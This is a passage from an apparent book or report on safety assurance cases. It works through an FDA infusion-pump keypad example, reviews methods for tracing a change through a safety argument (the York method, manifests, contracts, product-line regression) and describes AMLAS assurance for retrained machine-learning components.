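Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so Weinstock and Goodenough wrote one for a hypothetical pump. One branch of their case starts with the claim that the pump is safe, continues through accurate programming and entry of the intended data, and ends with the design of the keypad. FDA's example of key bounce belongs on that branch. The table below traces it from the top claim to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put its controls in place. The hazard and cause in the table come from FDA, but the numbers and versions are invented.

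| Step | What the manufacturer writes | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is safe for adults on general hospital wards | Safety case, issue 5 |
| Hazard | Over-infusion: the pump delivers 100 mL an hour when the nurse meant 10 | Hazard analysis, issue 4 |
| Cause | A key's contacts bounce and the software counts one press as two | Hazard analysis, issue 4 |
| Design requirement | One press of a key enters one digit | Requirements, version 2.1 |
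| Verification result | A test rig pressed keys 30,000 times with no doubled digits | Test report for software 3.2 and keypad revision C |
| Residual risk | A digit doubles in use and the pump's dose limits do not catch it | Risk management file, issue 6 |

When someone presses a key, its metal contacts can spring apart and touch again within a few milliseconds. Software usually ignores any further contact for a short time, which engineers call de-bouncing. FDA lists a failure of de-bouncing, a stuck key, and a user striking a key twice as possible causes of a wrong dose. De-bouncing doesn't prevent the user's mistake, because the software cannot distinguish an accidental second press from a deliberate one. Each cause therefore needs its own control and evidence.

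The test result is not enough. By the same arithmetic as for the Nimrod's accident-free hours, 30,000 presses without a fault give us 95% confidence only that fewer than one press in 10,000 registers twice. If a nurse presses ten keys to program the pump, a digit could still be doubled in one programming out of every 1,000. At that rate, a manufacturer with 10,000 of these pumps in use, each programmed once a day, would see ten such errors a day. A keypad that bad would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing the test.

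This is why Weinstock and Goodenough want the analysis of a design alongside its test results. For the keypad, engineers could measure how long the contacts bounce, including on worn keys, and show that the software ignores repeat signals for longer than that. They could also rely on a second control, the drug library. In many pumps, this is a list of recommended and absolute dose limits set by the hospital, and the pump warns the user about an entry outside them. If the library missed one doubled digit in 100, the worst rate consistent with the test would fall from ten errors a day to one every ten days.

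That calculation assumes the library is working properly whenever the keypad fails. FDA warns that someone may load the wrong library, and that users who see too many alerts start to ignore them. No test can determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer has to decide that itself and justify the threshold it used.

Over-infusion has other causes that need their own branches. Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pumps let patients give themselves an extra dose of painkiller, called a bolus, by pressing a button. The pump must withhold the bolus if the last dose was too recent, but it cannot do this reliably if its record of past doses is corrupt.

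The Open PCA Pump, a research design from Kansas State University, is a fuller example. Its developers have published more than 80 pages of requirements, models of the pump's architecture and an assurance case, according to *Architecturally Integrated Hazard Analyses for Medical Application Platforms*. In *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump*, Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues carry out their risk analysis on a model of the architecture, which lets them trace a hazard to a particular component. The design is realistic, but as a research pump it has no history of adverse events to check the assurance case against.

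### Which pump did the engineers test?

The right-hand column of the table matters as soon as anything changes. For example, the manufacturer might buy its keypads from a new supplier and leave the software unchanged. If the new contacts bounce for longer, the old de-bounce interval may be too short, and a test of keypad revision C cannot rule that out.

FDA asks for a nine-part record of each verification test, and two of the parts help an auditor match the evidence to a version of the device. In these, the manufacturer describes the unit it tested and how that unit relates to the finished device, and justifies any use of a prototype. The other seven parts cover the requirement and why it matters, the pass criteria, the method, how closely the set-up resembled clinical use, the results, the analysis and the conclusions. A complete record contains most of what the auditor needs to make the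 match.

A pump also comes in many configurations, with different tubing, reservoirs and flow limits. FDA wants the manufacturer to test every configuration, or to test representative ones and explain why the results apply to the rest. That explanation is itself an argument, and it can fail when the manufacturer adds a new infusion set years later.

Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) has a version number (1.0.0) and date on every page, so a claim can cite the exact wording it depends on. Engineers can then record the links in a table called a trace matrix. Slides from an INCOSE (2011) systems engineering symposium show one that lists overdose as the hazard, an overfilled device as a cause, the control required, and the items linked to that control.

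FDA treats a version mismatch as a hazard as well as a record-keeping problem. Its list of software hazards includes "Incorrect software version", which can happen when nobody installs an update or somebody installs the wrong one. A sound assurance case for software 3.2 does not show that a pump still running 3.0 is safe. The manufacturer can prove what it shipped, but the hospital sets the drug library and may be slow to install updates, so some of the evidence is outside the manufacturer's control. It helps if the pump checks its own library and sounds an alarm when there is a mismatch.

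### What reviewers look for

FDA does not publish a count of the faults its reviewers find in safety cases. Its guidance does contain a list of recommendations based on their experience, and most of them look like responses to recurring trouble. Manufacturers should:

- argue separately that the hazard analysis is complete, since a reviewer cannot tell what is missing from a tidy list;
- justify the thresholds they used to call a control acceptable;
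- trace every hazardous situation to at least one control, and show that they have verified and validated every control in the final design;
- add a summary if they use a format of their own, so that reviewers can find their way around.

Reviewers also compare the case with reports from pumps already in use. This is a good way to counter the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases worry about, because the manufacturer did not choose the evidence. If a company claims its alarm is reliable but hospitals keep reporting alarms that fail to sound on a similar pump, the reviewer has strong grounds to challenge the claim.

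Richard Chapman, FDA's contact for questions about safety cases, gave a talk called *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), which consists almost entirely of what the guidance says about evidence. Chapman highlights the treatment of known software bugs. A manufacturer may leave a bug unfixed, but it has to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, check every part of the software that uses the faulty section, and explain why the bug cannot hurt anyone.

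The guidance explains what to submit much better than it explains how a reviewer should decide whether the argument succeeds. *Insulin Pump Software Certification*, a 2013 paper, made a similar criticism of the guidance available then. Two reviewers could agree that a manufacturer had supplied every item and still disagree about whether the pump was safe.

Industry has since written its own advice for manufacturers in TIR38, a technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). It explains how to write an assurance case for a pump submission and works through a hypothetical device. According to AAMI (2019), the case should serve as a detailed risk management report, and the manufacturer should maintain it as part of the risk management file that the international standard ISO 14971 calls for. This is sensible because engineers already keep that file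 up to date, while a separate safety case could easily be filed away and ignored, like the ones Haddon-Cave criticised. AAMI also describes the safety case as one of FDA's "requirements", but strictly it is a recommendation. A company may use another approach that satisfies the law, though few companies will want to risk delaying a product by doing so.

People are tempted to copy a worked example. FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse argument patterns and earlier cases, provided they make sure the old reasoning applies to the new pump.

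### Reviewers and inspectors

A 510(k) reviewer reads what the company submits, while an inspector visits the factory to examine how the company designs its pumps, makes them and handles complaints. Either can find problems the other would miss. A reviewer might notice that nobody has considered worn keys, and an inspector might discover that the company has no proper record of which keypads it tested.

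FDA sometimes inspects a pump manufacturer before clearing its submission. It considers whether the pump has new technology, whether inspectors have visited in the past two years and looked at a similar product, and whether they found violations last time. A submission that changes a pump to correct failures in use can also prompt a visit. FDA introduced these inspections after Class I recalls rose sharply from 2003 and its inspectors often found that the companies involved had broken its quality system rules. It can withhold clearance because of what an inspector finds, even if the written case is good.

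FDA tells inspectors to carry out a comprehensive inspection that includes the company's procedures for reporting adverse events, but it does not specifically ask them to check the safety case's evidence against the company's files. An inspector may do this anyway. If not, a reviewer could accept the keypad report in good faith and an inspector could approve the company's procedures without either of them opening the original test log. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod case suggests how easily this can happen when each party assumes that another has done the checking.

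After a pump goes on sale, the manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that the pump may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. A fail-safe does not remove this duty. These reports are useful for the safety case because a fail-safe that protects the patient may also reveal that a claim about the component whose failure triggered it was false.

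### Do assurance cases make pumps safer?

There is very little evidence either way. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, working under contract to NASA, have made the most direct attempts to find some. Their *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) presents twelve examples of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviews the methods for evaluating them. The examples show how organisations use assurance cases, but not how the same organisations would have done without them.

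The three returned to the question in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). Habli and colleagues point out that they relied on interviews about people's own experience and on published literature, which contained very little systematic research. The result was seven claims about assurance cases: they are successful where suitable, are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, organise information better, deal with modern certification problems, offer an efficient route to certification, and help a company establish that it took due care.

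Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to study easily. "Successful where suitable" is the weakest, since anyone can explain away a failure by calling the method unsuitable. The others are mostly about the work of getting a system approved, and an assurance case could organise information well and speed up certification without preventing any overdoses.

The missing evidence has not come from health care. In a 2016 study funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity, Sujan and others looked to other industries for lessons about safety cases. Habli and colleagues cite the study as drawing attention to the lack of empirical evaluation. Such a review can report other industries' experience, but it can't report how much safety cases helped if those industries never measured the benefit.

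*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with people who work on safety-critical software systems, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners about how they review a case and come to trust it. Interviews are a good way to find out what makes reviewing difficult, but they can't establish whether reviewers who feel confident are right.

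A comparison of pump recalls before and after 2014 would be hard to interpret because FDA made several other changes as part of the same initiative. It offered to analyse manufacturers' software for programming errors, emphasised testing in realistic settings and encouraged users to report more problems. Reports could therefore rise while pumps were getting safer, and if recalls fell, nobody could tell how much the safety cases had contributed.

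The value of safety cases also depends on what they are compared with. Even without one, a competent hazard analysis ought to find key bounce, and a trace matrix can link it to a control and a test. The safety case adds the reasons why the evidence is enough. Those reasons seem valuable to me in the keypad example, where 30,000 error-free presses supported much less than they appeared to, but a good statistician could have noticed this from the test report. Some critics would rather spend the effort on detailed standards for each type of device, which Habli and colleagues accept as a credible alternative.

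A large trial would be very expensive, because a company would have to do its safety work twice. A smaller experiment on reviewing looks feasible. Researchers could plant known faults in several pump submissions, give some reviewers the full safety case and others the same evidence with only a trace matrix, and count the faults each group found in a fixed time. This would test whether the safety case's argument helps reviewers find faults, which is one of the main reasons for asking for it, although it would not measure injuries.

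### When a manufacturer modifies a cleared pump

FDA expects that most changes to an infusion pump could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness and so will need a new 510(k). If the pump already has a safety case, the manufacturer should have been maintaining it and can revise it for the submission. If it has none, FDA expects the manufacturer to write one, even if the pump has been on sale for years. If a change to the pump's technology or intended use is so large that the pump no longer counts as equivalent to its predicate, the manufacturer may face the more demanding approval process for high-risk devices.

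Requiring a whole new assurance case after a small change makes someone finally review the old parts of the design, which is a clear benefit. But it also gives the manufacturer a reason not to fit a better keypad to an ageing pump, because doing so could mean justifying everything else. I don't know how often this happens, but regulators should worry about any rule that discourages improvements.

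Requiring a new submission for each significant change is workable when a company revises its pump every few years, but it would be a poor fit for a learned component that the company retrains every month. FDA now has an alternative for such devices, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

FDA leaves the manufacturer to work out which parts of its safety case a change affects. For the new keypad, the hazard and the design requirement can stay the same. The engineers have to repeat the 30,000 presses, measure the bounce of the new contacts and compare it with the interval in the software. They also have to check whether the new keypad introduces a new cause of the hazard, such as keys so close together that a nurse wearing gloves presses two at once. Searching the old case for "revision C" would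 not reveal such a cause.

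## Tracing a change through a safety argument: the York method

The FDA expects a manufacturer that changes a pump to revise its safety case, but leaves the manufacturer to work out which claims the change has put in doubt. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) gives a procedure for doing this, which later researchers have automated and refined. The procedure, like GSN, comes from the University of York, and it relies on a diagram of the argument.

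Rolls-Royce funded the work, and its safety engineers helped to identify the problems. Changes that looked harmless could turn out to matter. Engineers struggled to see the knock-on effects of a change in a long text document, and they had no systematic way to justify how much of the case they revised. Many safety cases also had unwritten assumptions, which anyone updating the case had to work out first.

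Each line in a GSN diagram records that one element depends on another, so engineers can start at the element a change has affected and follow the lines from there. They trace the damage before deciding how to repair it. A repair can cause new damage, so they may have to repeat the process.

### A flaw in a reactor's timing analysis

The paper's worked example is part of the safety case for a computer that controls a nuclear reactor. When something goes wrong, the computer has to quickly shut down, or "trip", the reactor. The table simplifies the relevant part of the argument.

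| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Response claim | The system responds in less than 5 seconds |
| Analysis claim | Analysis of the code puts the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds |
| Timing report | The results of that analysis |
| Assumption | The instruction times used in the analysis are correct |
| Test claim | The slowest response measured in tests is 2.4 seconds |

The timing report supports the analysis claim. The analysis claim and the test claim each support the response claim.

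The procedure begins when someone recognises a challenge to the safety case (step 1). In the example, the case has already been accepted when engineers discover a flaw in the software tool that produced the timing report.

Other challenges are harder to notice. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers will respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption then no longer holds, even though no component has changed. Engineers can only catch such changes if they routinely collect reports from the system in use.

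Next, the engineers express the challenge as a change to a particular element of the diagram (step 2). An argument takes as given the requirements it has to meet, its evidence, and its context, and a challenge from outside always begins as a change to one of these. Here the engineers draw a cross over the timing report.

The engineers then follow the effect through the structure (step 3). Without a sound timing report, the analysis claim has lost its support, which could undermine the response claim. But the response claim also rests on the tests, which did not use the faulty tool, and the slowest measured response was less than half the permitted time. The engineers therefore have some reason to think the response claim is still true.

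Step 4 is to decide how to recover. In general, engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context, or find more evidence. For the reactor, they could accept the damage and rely on the tests, or postpone the repair until they have other changes to make. They could also discard the analysis and build a different argument. Kelly and McDermid think the best option is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, because only the tool was at fault. The engineers first check whether this would damage anything else. They find that it wouldn't, but are reminded that the new analysis needs the same assumption about instruction times.

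Relying on the tests alone would be riskier than it looks from the 2.4-second figure. Tests measure only the paths through the code that they run, while the analysis was meant to find the slowest path. Without the analysis, nobody knows how close the tests came to the worst case.

Finally, the engineers repair the argument (step 5). Although damage spreads up from the evidence, they start with the highest damaged claim, because it determines what the claims below it have to establish. If the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds, the response claim can stay as it is. The engineers change the figure in the analysis claim from 2.7 to 2.9 and cite the new timing report instead of the old one.

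### How damage spreads

The rules for step 3 depend on the kind of element challenged. A challenge to an item of evidence spreads to every claim that relies on it. A challenge to a claim spreads up to the claims it supports, down to whatever supports it (which may now support the wrong thing), and sideways to its context. A challenge to a context element or assumption spreads to the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim. The challenge can then spread from each of those elements by the same rules.

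A change of context can therefore do much more damage than the loss of one piece of evidence. For example, the top claim about the hospital's linen cart has the floor plan of Block B as context. If the hospital decides to use the cart in Block C, every claim below it is in doubt. The corridors may be darker, which affects the detector, and the floors may be more slippery, which affects the brake. If the hospital instead discovers that somebody mislabelled the 20,000 test photographs, it loses only those results. The two-week corridor trial still supports the claim about the detector, and the claim about the brake is unaffected.

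Lost evidence can be just as serious when a claim has no other support, as with the cart's single braking test. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend preparing for change by supporting important claims with different kinds of evidence, each sufficient by itself. They also recommend safety margins, which they compare to the crumple zone of a car. If a hazard must occur less than once in a million years and the analysis puts it at less than once in ten million, the estimate can get ten times worse before it no longer supports the claim above it. A cart that stops in 2.9 metres when the limit is three has almost no margin.

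Different kinds of evidence protect a claim only if no single change can invalidate them all. Suppose the reactor's operator replaces the processor. The old instruction times no longer apply, so the engineers put a cross over that assumption and follow the rules to the analysis claim. But the tests also ran on the old processor. The assumption appears only in the analysis branch of the diagram, so following it downwards won't lead the engineers to the tests. They have to realise for themselves that the same change challenges the tests too.

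### Why an engineer has to judge the result

The rules identify everything a change may have affected, which is usually more than it did affect. A line between two elements shows that one relies on the other, but not how much or in what way. An engineer who applied the rules mechanically, tracing damage up, down and sideways from each claim, could put a cross over most of a diagram. Kelly and McDermid deliberately accept this pessimism. Their software prompts the engineer to consider each possible effect, and the engineer decides which ones to pursue.

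They suggest writing down the reasons for each decision that an element is unaffected. An auditor can check a reason such as "the brake test didn't use the detector", but can't tell from a missing cross whether anyone considered the question.

The diagram also leaves out some dependencies. For example, engineers often list the ways each component can fail, with a failure rate for each, and then use those rates in a fault tree to calculate how likely the failures are to combine into a hazard. If the list changes, the fault tree is out of date. But GSN has no line to connect two items of evidence, so the engineers have to trace such links separately before they turn to the diagram.

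### Finding out-of-date evidence automatically

In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate propose filling this gap by giving each item of evidence a version number and a manifest, which lists everything used to produce the evidence and the version of each. If a manifest lists one version of something and the argument elsewhere refers to a later version, a program could highlight the evidence as suspect.

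The York example is a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles, which lose power to their steering and brakes if the engine runs dry. Engineers used the checking tool Uppaal to show that the software could not get stuck. The manifest for that result lists Uppaal 1.5 and version 1.0 of the software's architecture. If an engineer simplified the architecture by merging two of its five parts, producing version 1.1, the program would highlight the Uppaal result, even if the engineer was thinking only about how the gauge estimates fuel.

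If the inputs have their own manifests, the program can follow the chain further, from a fault tree to the failure rates it used and then to the tests that produced them. Listing the tools also helps. In the reactor example, searching for the faulty version of the timing tool would have found every other result that depended on it.

A manifest can't show whether a change matters. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the architecture document would create a new version and make the evidence look out of date. A manifest would also miss a change to a component if the supplier kept the same version number. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not implemented their proposal or tested whether it was worth the effort, although programmers have long used the same principle in tools such as *make*, which rebuilds whatever is older than its inputs.

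### Too many false alarms

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed the automated methods published between 2000 and 2020. They started with the tools in an earlier survey, went through the proceedings of ten conference series, searched six databases and followed up references. They found 65 papers describing 26 approaches, including the York method.

Their main finding is that 17 of the 26 methods they compared can flag elements that a change has not affected. Three others avoid this problem by regenerating parts of the argument, and the remaining six mostly handle narrow kinds of change or system. Fifteen of the 26 find only the elements that a change affects directly, and only two attempt to measure how large the effect is.

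Cârlan and colleagues also found no method that handles a changed assumption about a system's surroundings, and concluded that an engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on it. The York rules cover this case, but only by marking everything below the assumption, so the engineer still has to do the same checks.

The review shows that most of these methods can raise false alarms, but not how often they do, because the reviewers judged each method from its published description and did not run them all on the same changes. Two of the reviewers had also helped to develop some of the methods. More importantly, the reviewers scored the methods on false alarms but not on missed effects, which are more dangerous. Still, false alarms waste time, and engineers who see a diagram full of crosses may start to ignore them, as nurses do when they see too many dose warnings.

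Researchers at McMaster University and the University of Toronto have tried to reduce false alarms. In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (2017), Kokaly, Salay and colleagues turned the York rules into an algorithm. It takes models of the old and new systems, a list of the differences between them, and a set of links between parts of the system and elements of the safety case. It then labels each element "revise" if its content refers to something that has changed, "recheck" if it might no longer be true or valid, and "reuse" otherwise.

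The example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A controller checks the speed before powering the door, and a separate switch cuts the power at higher speeds in case the controller fails. If the manufacturer removes the switch, the algorithm labels eight elements "revise" and four "recheck".

Kokaly and colleagues offer six ways to make the algorithm more precise. One links parts of the system to individual terms in a claim, so an engineer revises only the words about the switch. By their formula, this reduces the work from 48 units to 28. However, they chose the effort values for illustration, and the algorithm still marks the same twelve elements. They did not calculate how much work the other five improvements would save.

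Another improvement is a table listing the kinds of change each link is sensitive to. Suppose the door's possible states were "open" and "closed", and engineers add "stuck". A claim about what happens when the door is open is unaffected, but a claim about what happens when it is *not closed* now also covers a stuck door. The algorithm can also leave a conclusion unmarked when several claims are each enough to support it and at least one is unaffected, as with the reactor. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion may then deserve less confidence, even if it is still true.

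Removing the switch also makes the controller's safety requirement stricter, which an engineer could easily miss. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from A to D, with stricter development and testing for higher grades. With two independent safeguards, the manufacturer could divide a grade C requirement into grade B for the controller and grade A for the switch. Without the switch, the controller has to meet grade C alone. The controller is unchanged and its test results are still accurate, but they are not enough for grade C. One of the six improvements builds the standard's grading rules into the algorithm so that it can detect this effect.

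The researchers claim that their algorithm never misses an affected element, but this depends on whether the links are complete and an expert has filled in the tables correctly. The algorithm also can't detect when a new component needs new claims.

### Containing a change with contracts

Engineers can also try to stop damage from spreading by dividing the safety case into modules joined by contracts. The damage stays inside one module as long as the new version of that module gives the others the same guarantee under the same conditions.

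For example, the cart's detector might guarantee to report everyone within six metres, provided the corridor lights are on. If detector 2.4 needs brighter light than the old one, the condition has changed, and the engineers have to revisit the part of the case that deals with lighting.

Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, developed several techniques based on this idea and called the preliminary results promising. He noted that earlier researchers had paid little attention to how engineers should derive the contracts. Some of his contracts include thresholds that engineers can compare with data from the system in use, which could help them recognise a challenge as well as contain it.

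A related technique, SANESAM, uses the probability of failure to measure how much change an argument can tolerate. Suppose a hazard has an estimated probability of one in ten million a year, against a limit of one in a million, and half of the estimate comes from a single valve. The valve could become 19 times as likely to fail before the total reached the limit, so a replacement twice as likely to fail would not threaten the claim. Cârlan and colleagues rate this technique as free of false alarms, but it works only for hardware with known failure rates.

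A contract covers only the effects its authors thought of. If detector 2.4 needs more computing power and shares a computer with the brake controller, it could meet its contract's requirements for detecting people and still make the cart brake too late. The Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems show that two parts can endanger each other without exchanging anything a contract would list.

### Product lines and evidence regression

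Many manufacturers sell a family of related products. Ten optional features can produce up to 1,024 products, far too many to write a safety case for each. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal method for writing one assurance case for the whole family and working out how a change affects it. Each claim has a condition that specifies which products it applies to. Most claims are about a mathematical model of how the system behaves, such as a diagram of its possible states.

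The method uses the labels "reuse", "revise" and "recheck", but with stricter meanings than in the sliding-door example. "Reuse" means the claim still holds, "revise" means it is no longer supported, and "recheck" means the method cannot determine which is the case.

The York method starts at the top of the argument and works down, checking whether each claim still has all the sub-claims it needs. Suppose the argument lists all three alarms in a device and claims that the device always reaches a safe state after each one. If engineers add a fourth alarm, the method searches the new model, finds four alarms, and labels that part of the argument "revise". It can therefore detect some of the missing claims that Kokaly and colleagues' algorithm could not.

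The method then works up from the evidence. For each item, it applies a short procedure called evidence regression:

1. If the claim does not refer to a model that has changed, label the evidence "reuse".
2. If it does, and there is an automatic way to find out whether the claim still holds, use the label that this gives. Repeating the original check counts, if it is cheap enough.
3. Otherwise, label the evidence "recheck".

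A claim receives the worst label found among its sub-claims and the reasoning that connects them. "Revise" is worse than "recheck", which is worse than "reuse". For a product family, a claim's label can vary by product. If a change affects only devices with a wireless connection, the method can label the same claim "recheck" for those devices and "reuse" for the rest.

Murphy and colleagues prove that if the top claim is labelled "reuse", the updated argument still supports it. This is a much stronger guarantee than an engineer's opinion, but it applies only to arguments built from formal templates. The method applies the label "recheck" to any reasoning written by hand and to everything below it. People write most safety cases by hand in ordinary language, so for those the method would save the engineer little, if any, checking.

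The reactor example shows two other limitations. Taking the worst label ignores the value of having different kinds of evidence, so the response claim would become "recheck" whenever the analysis did, even if the tests were unaffected. The method also would not have detected the faulty timing tool, because it looks for changes to models of the system and assumes that the support for a claim that mentions no model, such as "this tool gives correct results", always remains valid.

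### Can anyone say what a change touches?

All of these methods assume that someone can identify what has changed and which parts of the safety case it affects. The York procedure relies on an engineer to do this. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate's method requires a new version number, Kokaly and colleagues' method requires a list of differences and a complete set of links, and Murphy and colleagues' method takes the set of changed models as an input. If this information is wrong, even a correct algorithm will trace the wrong change.

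*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) provides some evidence about how well engineers can trace the effects of a change. It is based on interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. The software had been evolving since the 1980s and contained over a million lines of code. Before changing any of it, a developer had to fill in a form listing the modules, documents and tests the change would affect. The completed forms became part of the safety case that the company gave to an outside assessor.

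The study is best known for its estimate that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on this analysis, based on about one analysis a week at one to two hours each. That may be too low. Of the 12 engineers whose average times the paper reports, seven said an analysis took four hours or more, which is at least 200 hours a year at one a week. But some of them probably included time spent understanding the problem, which they would have had to do anyway.

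The engineers' doubts about their answers are more worrying than the hours they spent. They found it harder to identify affected requirements, specifications and tests than affected code. This is a problem for safety cases, which consist largely of such documents. One engineer said of his own analyses, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not," and added that nobody else judged them. Another had seen newcomers fill in the form just to get an issue through the process. Fourteen people at one company can't represent the industry, but they worked under a formal safety standard with an outside assessor, so there is little reason to expect less careful companies to do better.

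In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), designers prepare for change by tagging claims that will need evidence later or monitoring in use, and they estimate what it would cost to renew the evidence. When the system changes, engineers first review the tagged claims alongside monitoring logs and incident reports. This should speed up the response to changes the designers anticipated, but an unexpected change may affect a claim that nobody tagged.

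Researchers could test the assumption by collecting past changes that later caused accidents or recalls, giving engineers only what was known when each change was made, and checking whether they marked the claim that turned out to be false. Kokaly and colleagues left a large industrial trial of their own method for future work.

When ordinary software changes, engineers at least have a reliable place to start, because they can list every line of code that differs between the two versions. They have no such list for a retrained model.

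## Retraining a machine-learning component: AMLAS and transfer assurance

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Retraining may change millions of them slightly, and nobody can tell from those changes what the model will do differently. The assurance case for a learned component therefore has to rest on other things, such as its requirements, data and tests.

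AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form. A related York proposal, transfer assurance, would let developers keep part of the case after retraining.

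### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside model development. Each stage has a GSN pattern and a list of the documents developers need in order to complete that pattern.

| Stage | Claim | What the developers produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component, and the safety requirements allocated to the component |
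| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the model are a valid translation of the component's safety requirements | Results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | A justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data, and checks that the data meet the requirements |
| 4. Learning | The team chose a suitable model and trained it properly | A development log and results on internal test data |
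| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Independent test results, a justification of the test data and, where possible, mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the system | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and integration test results |

The journal article uses the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In stage 1, safety engineers first consider the car as a whole. They consider how many missed signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how far away the car must detect a sign to stop comfortably. They then set requirements for the detector. Because the camera takes many frames of each sign, the detector can miss a sign in a few of them. It must find a sign in 95% of the frames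 taken within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In stage 2, the developers turn these into requirements they can train and test a model against. They ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors into a single score. It is convenient for comparing models but risky as a safety requirement, because a retrained model could miss more signs, raise fewer false alarms and keep the same score. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, and they acknowledge that defining precise safety metrics is still an open problem.

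Stage 3 requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example's photographs come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. In stage 4, the team trains many candidate models and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. In stage 5, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on deliberately difficult images and find how thick the fog can get before the score drops below 0.90.

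In stage 6, the engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's own computer, because it stores the weights less precisely than the developers' machines did, which could make the model less accurate. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use. Monitoring can expose a gap as far back as stage 1. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, use in hospitals revealed a hazard they hadn't foreseen, in which the system detected a cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

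Several teams have built cases with AMLAS, including one for a satellite system that detects wildfires and one for software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes what its authors believe was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS, for a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator. These projects are good evidence that people can follow the method, but not that a case built this way remains valid after retraining. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

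### Why retraining puts so much in doubt

Safety engineers traditionally want a critical system to change as little as possible. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* (Terrosi, 2022) points out that machine learning encourages developers to change it often.

The effects of such changes are hard to confine because, in a typical neural network, the same weights help to produce the answer for every image. Adding photographs of wheelchairs to the training data could therefore make the linen cart's detector worse at seeing people in white coats. The answer for any image could change even if the program that runs the detector stays identical. In ordinary software, a programmer who edits the code that handles wheelchairs can often show that the rest of the program never uses the edited lines. Training also involves chance, so a developer who repeats it on the same data will usually get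 a slightly different model.

In the AMLAS patterns, the model and its data are context for the claim that the model meets its requirements, so by the York rules retraining puts that claim and everything below it in doubt. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues dealt with updates in a separate claim in AMLAS's forerunner, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They wanted the system's safety case to argue that developers manage each update and provide evidence that it introduces no dangerous errors. They did not expect safety-critical systems to use models that keep learning while in operation. The 2025 version of AMLAS has no such claim and instead has developers repeat stage 6 whenever they update the component. Repeating stage 6 can't be enough for a retrained model unless somebody has also renewed the evidence from the earlier stages.

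Frequent retraining also makes the verification data less useful. According to the forerunner paper, the assurance team should never share this data with the developers until they have a final model, but a developer who retrains every month never has one. If the team reports that detector 2.4 failed on images of people in dark clothing, the developer will sensibly collect more such images for 2.5. The same verification set is then a weaker test, because its earlier results have guided the training. The assurance team needs fresh images for at least some releases, and it should record which releases it has tested on each set.

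### A better average and a worse detector

Suppose the cart's developer tests both versions of the detector on the same 1,000 images, each with a person in it. The old model detects the person in 950 images and the new one in 960. The new model appears slightly better, but the totals do not show which answers changed.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 |
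| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flips" for the 20 cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flips" for the 30 that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases, here 2%. The paper uses this rate to measure how much a new model has got worse on some cases, even if it is better overall.

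Now suppose that 50 of the images show patients who have fallen to the floor, and that these 50 include all 20 negative flips and none of the positive flips.

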